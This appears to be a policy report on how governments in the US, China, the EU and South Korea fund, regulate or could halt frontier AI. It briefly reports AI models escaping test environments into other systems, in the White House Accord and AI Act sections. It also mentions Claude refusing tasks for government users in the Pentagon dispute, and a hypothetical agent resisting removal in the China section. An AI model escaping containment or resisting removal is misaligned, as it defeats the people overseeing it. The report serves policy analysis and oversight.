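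In November 2025 Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department and other science agencies to use AI in research and to share government data with companies and universities. The next month 24 companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed memorandums of understanding to take part (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*). The order can direct the Energy Department's laboratories, but only Congress can give them more money. The mission mainly helps scientists use AI, and it helps frontier companies less directly by giving them customers and scientific data.

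The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns safety. It directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

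*Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump had postponed a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could dull America's technological edge. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the earlier draft would have given the government 90 days for its review. Someone who thinks a lead of months is decisive would see a 90-day delay as a serious setback, so fear of losing the race probably helped to shorten the review. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the order a step forward but wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

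### The federal government against state AI laws

Because Congress has passed no general law on AI, states have written their own. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order to stop them. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

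An executive order cannot override a state law unless Congress has given the president or an agency the power to do so. The Constitution puts federal laws above state laws, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the order.

The administration therefore has to persuade judges that each law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. It can argue that a state law interferes with trade between states, since a developer would struggle to train a separate model for California. But a 2023 Supreme Court decision makes that argument harder to win. The Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all of the pigs affected.

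In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and judges are free to interpret it differently.

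Pressure on states may work even without a court victory. Colorado's 2024 act set rules to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law that relies mostly on notifying people. The lawsuit may have contributed to that change, but Colorado had already postponed the act in August 2025, months before Trump's order.

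Congress could decide by law whether states may regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a tax bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan draft bill in June would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, and drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

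Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then introduced a narrower bill. Representative Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) says the bill would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not add their own duties in those three areas, but they could still enforce general laws and protect children.

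The House referred the bill to two committees in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, committees had cleared 11 AI bills, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does. That version may do better in January, when Democrats take control of the House, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want because they would still have to follow the strictest state's laws.

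Until Congress acts, state laws stand unless a court blocks them.

| State | Law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish safety plans and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| Texas | Responsible AI Governance Act | Bans certain harmful uses, such as AI meant to encourage self-harm | In force since January 2026 |
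| New York | RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires transparency from frontier developers | Passed in 2026 |

None of these laws stops a company from training a larger model. They could slow down a company whose safety plan is expensive to follow, but the three aimed at frontier developers mostly require disclosure. States influence the pace of AI more through electricity and land. A state can delay a data centre for years by refusing to connect it to the grid, and Trump's order does little to prevent that.

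### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It says that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

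1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking systems they have no business in.
2. **An internal checking team** makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
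4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the other three and oversees repairs.

Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments and into other systems. The accord responds to those incidents, but it sets no standard for models, no limit on how fast companies may go and no penalty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start".

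A company that ignored the accord would break no law. If it falsely told customers or investors that it had an outside auditor, it could be liable under existing laws against deception. The accord leaves open the possibility that Congress will one day turn the four layers into law. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report incidents.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

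The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Antitrust law limits what they can agree on at those meetings and could hinder the joint slowdown Amodei proposes.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back new models for 90 days, or to cap the compute they use for training, a court could treat that as a deal to limit output, because customers would wait longer for better products.

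Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. An American society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry cannot justify restricting competition by saying that competition is dangerous. A company that loses such a case can owe its customers three times their losses, and executives can go to prison. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

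Companies have legally safer options. Each can slow down alone, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait. They can also share safety research, agree on how to test models, or jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them. Courts judge joint standards more leniently because the standards can help customers, but a standard written mainly to delay products would still be legally risky.

Congress could also exempt an agreement between AI companies to slow down from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Nobody has used it to slow an industry down, and Trump is unlikely to try because he thinks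 calls for a slowdown help China.

### How far the state can compel a company

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to force Anthropic to change its terms. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

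On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The court pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

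Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that these measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government could therefore threaten Anthropic with a loss many times larger than the value of their contract.

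The Pentagon had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| What it reviewed | The orders of 27 February and a designation under a defence procurement law | An exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems under a 2018 supply chain law |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won |
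| Main reason | The government punished the company for its public criticism | The Pentagon had good grounds to doubt that Claude would work as needed |

The courts saw the technical facts differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic cannot access its models once the Pentagon has installed them, so it could not switch them off in a war. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), focused on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude before installation. It noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad.

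Judge Lin wrote that one such refusal, at a public health agency, happened because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about the military version. But the appeals court's worry is reasonable in general, because nobody can fully predict what a trained model will refuse to do.

Both courts accepted that the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. They disagreed about whether it had punished Anthropic for speaking out or for turning down a contract term. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot order those contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

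Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the government was expected to appeal the Californian one. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other, arguing that it leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objects that the D.C. Circuit's ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

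Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it could force a company to drop its terms or retrain a model. He may not have needed the Act. He told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If one company refuses the government's terms, the government loses some quality and time but still has access to frontier AI, as long as another frontier developer accepts them.

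### How durable the support is

Some American support for AI would survive a change of president, and some could end in a day.

| Support | What it rests on | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax deductions for servers | The 2025 tax law | A new act of Congress |
| Chip grants and the Intel stake | The CHIPS Act and signed agreements | A new act for unspent money, while a president could try to sell the shares |
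| Defence contracts | Procurement law and yearly budgets | The Pentagon, or Congress when it sets the budget |
| Faster permits and federal land | A 2025 order that uses older laws | A new order, though signed leases would probably survive |
| Genesis Mission | A 2025 order and yearly budgets | A new order, or a lack of money |
| Voluntary testing before release | The order of June 2026 | A new order, or companies that decline |
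| Campaign against state laws | The order of December 2025 | A new order |
| Data centre spending | Private capital | Investors and company boards |

Export controls fall in between, because they rest on a 2018 statute but officials write the detailed rules.

The last change of president suggests that orders helping AI builders are more likely to last than orders making them report to the government. President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered officials to find and undo policies that got in the way of American AI. In January 2025 Biden had also ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. Trump revoked that order too, but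 his own order on permits kept the idea of offering federal land. A president elected by voters who dislike data centres might instead restore the reporting requirement and end the help for builders.

Laws last longer partly because Congress has trouble passing legislation. That has kept it from overriding state AI laws, and it would also protect the tax deductions from repeal.

Private money is by far the largest support for AI, and the one the government controls least. If investors withdrew, Congress could not easily replace their money. The four companies' $650 billion is roughly 70% of annual US defence spending. It is also about twice what NASA spent, in today's money, on the whole Apollo programme over 13 years.

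But the government would not need to replace all of this spending to keep frontier research going, because much of it pays for serving customers. After a crash, it could also rent or buy existing data centres cheaply. When telecoms companies went bankrupt in the early 2000s, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and other companies used them for years. AI chips lose value much faster than cables, so the government would have to act within a few years.

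## How China sustains AI through money and law

In China, as in the United States, private investors pay for most of the work on new models. The Chinese state does more to fund chips and data centres, and it has more control over companies. Officials can tell a company which chips to use, undo its sale to a foreign buyer or take its product offline, usually without winning in court first.

### From the 2017 plan to "AI Plus"

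China's national plans list priorities, and most contain no budget. Ministries, provinces and state banks look for projects that fit those priorities, partly because officials who deliver on them are more likely to be promoted.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan aimed for a core AI industry of 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by the same year. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports that, according to the industry ministry, the core industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. China reached the target five years early, at least by the government's own definition of the industry.

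China's legislature passed the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. The plan promises "extraordinary measures" to support AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). EUCLERA's translation, *15th Five-Year Plan*, shows what some of these might be. The government plans to expand national computing hubs, study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, encourage public bodies to buy or lease computing power, and increase tax deductions for companies' research. But none of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI directly. The closest is core digital industries' share of the economy, which is meant to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%, but this target is "anticipatory", not binding.

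The most specific AI targets come from AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. Beijing announced it in 2024, as Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* notes. In August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan With Economy-Wide Adoption Target* describes this as integrating AI into 90% of the economy. That would be much harder than meeting the official target, since people buying phones with built-in assistants could account for much of the required adoption.

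Caixin reports that just over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. To raise that share, the industry ministry has supported 18 pilot zones and introduced more than 5,000 companies to possible suppliers or customers, according to Caijing, a Chinese business news site.

### Announced money and spent money

The headline size of a Chinese state fund is usually what its founders plan to raise and invest over many years. Investors pay in gradually, and the fund's managers then look for companies to back. In a post that Sina republished in October 2026, the investment blog Zhantou Guancha compared the plans of several state funds with what they had received or invested. Yao (2026) gives similar figures for local funds in *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*.

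| Fund | Announced size, in yuan | What is known of the money |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion | About 5.4 billion traceable to companies |
| China Internet Investment Fund, 2017 | 100 billion | 30.1 billion paid in by investors |
| Shenzhen fund for AI, robots and other hardware, 2026 | 2 billion | 600 million in the first stage |
| Hunan fund for smart measuring equipment, 2026 | 1 billion | 789 million in the first stage |

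The national AI fund disclosed investments of 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of its money, in its first 21 months. At an even pace over its planned 13 years, it would have invested only about 13% by then. The true total is higher than 5.4 billion yuan because the fund has not disclosed the size of some investments.

Nearly all of the AI fund's money came from China's third state chip fund, which the government set up in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $50 billion). Adding the two funds together therefore counts 60 billion yuan twice.

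The national AI fund has invested only small amounts in China's best-known model developers. It put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek's first funding round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin. That bought 0.28% of DeepSeek. If this was the $7.4 billion round that *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) reported in June, the fund supplied about 2% of it. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more, with backing from the internet company Tencent. That round alone would be larger than the entire national AI fund, which is worth about $9 billion.

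The state is a much larger investor in technology as a whole. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes how state-backed money has reshaped Chinese start-up funding. Cities and provinces run many of the funds. In June 2026, for example, Beijing's state companies set up a 22 billion yuan fund for advanced industries, and Wuhan started a 1 billion yuan fund for AI and robots, according to Yao. Several chip companies have also pooled their own money in a 3.91 billion yuan fund in response to American restrictions, according to *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026).

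Beijing can raise far more than this. By late October 2026, it had placed 800 billion yuan (about $118 billion) of "new policy financial instruments", which state banks use to provide the initial capital for projects, according to Caixin. AI is only one of several priorities for this money, but about a tenth of it would replace DeepSeek's entire October funding round if private investors pulled out.

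Replacing all private money would be harder. Private AI investment is about 23 times higher in the United States than in mainland China, according to an estimate in ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026). This makes China's programme smaller but less exposed to a crash. Chinese companies have funded AI mainly from profits and share sales, and have borrowed less than American ones, so fewer would face creditors if enthusiasm faded.

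### Cheap computing and electricity

Local governments also lower the cost of building and using AI. Some give start-ups vouchers that pay part of their data-centre bills. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, along with 300 million for using models and 100 million for buying training data. These are upper limits, and the city pays only when companies use the vouchers.

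Electricity subsidies steer companies towards Chinese chips. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres, but only if they used domestic chips. Those chips reportedly needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to do the same work. A data centre using 50% more electricity at half price would still spend 25% less on power than one running H20s at full price (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). The subsidy can therefore make up for the chips' inefficiency, as long as China has power to spare.

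Data centres seem to receive more public money than model developers. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found that AI data centre projects had attracted more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021. Some of that money went to buildings that companies struggled to fill. In the new plan, the government warns against "low-efficiency or ineffective investment" and calls for nationwide monitoring of computing power to match idle capacity with companies that need it.

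### Public services and private research

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. Under Article 2, they do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public (AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

Officials made this exemption on purpose. An earlier draft covered anyone who developed generative AI products to serve the Chinese public. The final version dropped the word "develops" and applied only to those who serve the public directly, according to PwC's *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, notes that officials also added three articles to support the industry, including one that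 calls for "equal emphasis on development and security".

The exemption covers using AI to build better AI, the use that matters most to the winner-take-all claim. A Chinese company could train a model better than any on sale and use it to help build the next one, without registering either model under the Measures. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally. Chinese regulators could narrow the exemption, because the Measures do not define what counts as use by the public. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) predicts that regulators will decide case by case.

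The rules become strict once a company offers a model to the public. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Before filing, the developer tests the model against a technical standard that lists 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and privacy breaches. Under the version issued in 2024, the developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. A separate register, in use since 2022, covers algorithms that recommend or rank content.

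By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that run on someone else's filed model had completed a simpler local registration. In September and October, 133 services completed filing, about two a day. Filing may delay a product, but at that rate it is hardly stopping the industry.

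The CAC and the finance ministry founded the China Internet Investment Fund, which owns shares in several AI developers and chip companies. The CAC therefore has some interest in the success of the industry it regulates.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, similarly mixes support and control. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting algorithm research and building up computing power and training data, and it also calls for ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious security failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), which a large AI company could easily pay.

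China still had no general AI law in early December 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) recounts that the State Council announced in 2023 that it would work towards one. In August 2026, the legislature's bills included a chapter on self-driving vehicles in a road safety law, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). On 3 November, an official at the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, Caixin reports. Three days later, the legislature ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Without a general law, ministries can adjust the rules quickly, but companies have less protection if officials change their minds.

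### When the state says no

Chinese officials have already used their power over AI companies in several ways, though not always through published orders.

**Chips.** In November 2025 Reuters reported that the government had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Graylin describes similar pressure on some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release.

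**Travel.** The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The report relied on unnamed sources, and advice is weaker evidence of control than a formal ban would be.

**Foreign takeovers.** Manus, a company that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese regulators demanded that the companies undo the deal, and by August 2026 Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to ChinaTechNews. The regulators therefore still had power over the company after it moved abroad. Losing its American buyer did not ruin Manus, which raised $500 million in October, Peng reports.

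Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. It told developers that apps linked to ChatGPT lacked the permits they needed in China. Under the Measures, regulators can take technical steps against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

All four cases concern foreign influence or products for the public. There is no known case of Beijing stopping a Chinese company from training a more capable model because the model itself might be dangerous.

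### Adoption or superintelligence

Official texts cover adoption in much more detail than general AI. The five-year plan has a long section on AI Plus, with uses from crop breeding to care for the elderly, but only briefly mentions "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term for general AI can mean either AGI in the American sense or AI with many uses. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be self-reliant and oriented towards applications.

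Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict that customers would need much more of it. But Alibaba is also spending heavily on AI, and engineers who believe they can build superintelligence may try whether or not the government has made it a national goal.

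Analysts interpret this differently. Graylin thinks the United States is racing to build AGI while China concentrates on practical uses. He says that Chinese laboratories are commercial rivals far more than they are partners against America, and that the Chinese government knew little about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a deliberate "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts being a year or two behind on models for about a decade while it catches up in chips, and hopes to win through robots, drones and factories. The author infers that most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence, since a gap of that size would otherwise terrify them. He bases much of this on private conversations, and names Liang as an exception.

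The American Enterprise Institute saw Alibaba's plans as a sign that China would exploit an American ban on superintelligence. That is a reasonable prediction about Alibaba, but it doesn't show what Xi intends. Beijing's emphasis on adoption also doesn't prove that it has no interest in the frontier. Brookings attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to constraints on the industry. A government that badly wanted superintelligence but lacked chips might also emphasise robots and factories, because it could make progress there.

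Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is better evidence of its views on AI than its speeches are. It discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200s, whereas a leader who thought that a few months would decide the future would probably have bought as many as possible. But it has also let companies rent American chips abroad, so it hasn't given up on frontier AI.

These priorities could change. The researcher Meicen Sun told MIT FutureTech that five years ago Chinese science officials mostly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers see more confidence in the new plan. If AI research clearly began to speed itself up, Beijing could move money from adoption to frontier development without seeking voters' approval or waiting for a new law.

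### If the United States stopped

The parts of China's programme that Beijing emphasises most are the least dependent on American AI.

| Part of the programme | What it needs from abroad | Likely effect of an American halt |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models in factories, schools and offices | Little, since Chinese companies already have the models | Continues almost unchanged |
| Power stations, data centre buildings and robots | Some parts and equipment | Continues almost unchanged |
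| Making AI chips | Foreign chipmaking machines, spare parts and memory | Continues, at a pace that depends on export controls |
| Training better models | Nvidia chips, many of them rented abroad | Continues, but more slowly if those chips become unavailable |
| Learning from stronger models | New American models and published research | Fades as Chinese developers run out of new work to copy |

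Graylin notes that most Chinese models are still designed to run on Nvidia chips. Moving to another chip means rewriting software and fixing new faults, which takes engineers away from improving the model. For several years, companies could keep using the Nvidia chips they already own.

A strategy focused on adoption gives Beijing less reason to fund frontier development alone. Following is cheaper than leading because a follower can see which ideas worked. If American companies stopped, Chinese laboratories would have to pay for their own failed experiments, while factories could spend years adopting existing models under AI Plus. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would still compete for customers and investors. The best Chinese laboratory could also become the world leader, which should make it easier to raise money. Chinese companies would therefore very probably keep training better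 models unless the government intervened.

### What might lead Beijing to stop

Beijing would be most likely to stop companies if AI threatened the Communist Party's control. It already requires models to refuse questions on sensitive subjects, and an AI agent that spread across the Chinese internet and resisted removal would be a far greater threat than a model's answers. The government's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, lists losing control of AI as a risk. In the five-year plan, the government also promises monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI risks.

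Job losses could have a similar effect. The plan aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, and large numbers of unemployed graduates would worry a government that fears unrest. But Beijing could respond by limiting how companies use AI at work while letting research continue. It would be more likely to limit research after a serious accident, or in exchange for similar limits in the United States. The new incident channel with Washington might help convince Chinese leaders that an American accident was real.

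Beijing has shut down a large private industry before. In July 2021 it banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit, and the shares of leading tutoring companies lost most of their value within days. It could restrict AI training just as abruptly. Ministries could remove the research exemption without a legislative vote, and data centres depend on local governments for land and power.

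Enforcing the ban would take longer. Cities that have invested in AI companies would lose money if those companies closed, so some local officials might protect the companies. National monitoring of computing power would help Beijing find large training runs, but foreign governments would not automatically see the results. Beijing could also exempt military laboratories without telling them.

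## How other governments sustain AI programmes

If the United States and China both stopped, frontier AI would keep improving only if a third country could carry it on. Many governments pay for national models or data centres, and their announcements make it hard to tell which of them could. Four questions help:

1. Who owns the chips?
2. Who trained the model, and did they start from someone else's?
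3. How close is the model to the frontier?
4. Which law would let a foreign supplier cut the programme off?

The chips that other governments use for AI are usually subject to American export law, which covers Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The United States could stop new deliveries, spare parts and software updates. It could not easily disable chips or open-weight models that a country already had.

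### The European Union's gigafactories

The European Union (EU) has spent €2.6 billion on 19 "AI factories", computing centres attached to its public supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and its member states. These factories are too small for frontier work. The best of them will develop "mainly middle-range AI models", according to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, the law that authorises the next step.

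The EU next plans to build up to seven AI "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000. In July 2026, the European Commission presented this as a €30 billion effort, with €20 billion from private investors. But Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion of EU money is committed and that the chips will still be American.

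The EU promises to buy computing time from its AI gigafactories once they are running, but it won't pay to build them, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Its purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and member states must at least match them. For a site with €4 billion of equipment, the EU would pay up to €680 million, so the €1 billion would cover its maximum share of one such site and about half its share of another. A further €4 billion depends on the EU's budget after 2027.

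State-aid rules also shape the scheme. EU treaties forbid national subsidies that distort competition unless the Commission approves them, but the ban applies only to aid that a national government is responsible for granting. EuroHPC JU therefore told member states that they would have no role in choosing the winners. It warned that even limiting support to projects within its own borders might give a government too much control over which companies got the money. France, for example, can help pay for a gigafactory in France but can't use the scheme to select a French company.

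Progress has been slow. In October the organisers postponed the first deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of early offers is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. A more significant delay came in November, when the organisers moved the deadline for one of the two groups of sites to 4 February 2027 because some governments had not finished budgeting their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

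The centres should open within 18 months of selection, so probably not before the second half of 2028. At its current pace, METR's time horizon would double about six times by then. American cloud companies may also be among the main customers, and the tender lets them serve their own users outside the scheme's sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out that Europe is trying to depend less on these companies.

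Europe's leading developer, Mistral, has moved faster with private money. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. South Korea's Samsung led the round, Euronews reports in *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral trains its own models and is buying its own chips, but they come from Nvidia. Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). The deal helps Mistral pay for its data centres but leaves less capacity for European models.

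### The AI Act and its enforcement

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and follow copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began in August 2025.

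Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for AI models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

The EU AI Act would probably not stop a European company from continuing frontier research. It exempts military AI, models that developers build and use only for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model goes on the market. The rules matter more at release, when a small developer may find compliance expensive.

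The first major cases may involve American companies. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after their AI agents escaped from tests. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission has much less power over how companies build models than over how they sell them.

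### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, commits the government to supporting data centres, training data and research. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of AI in sensitive areas such as health care. The law does little to hinder the building of larger models, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000) and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

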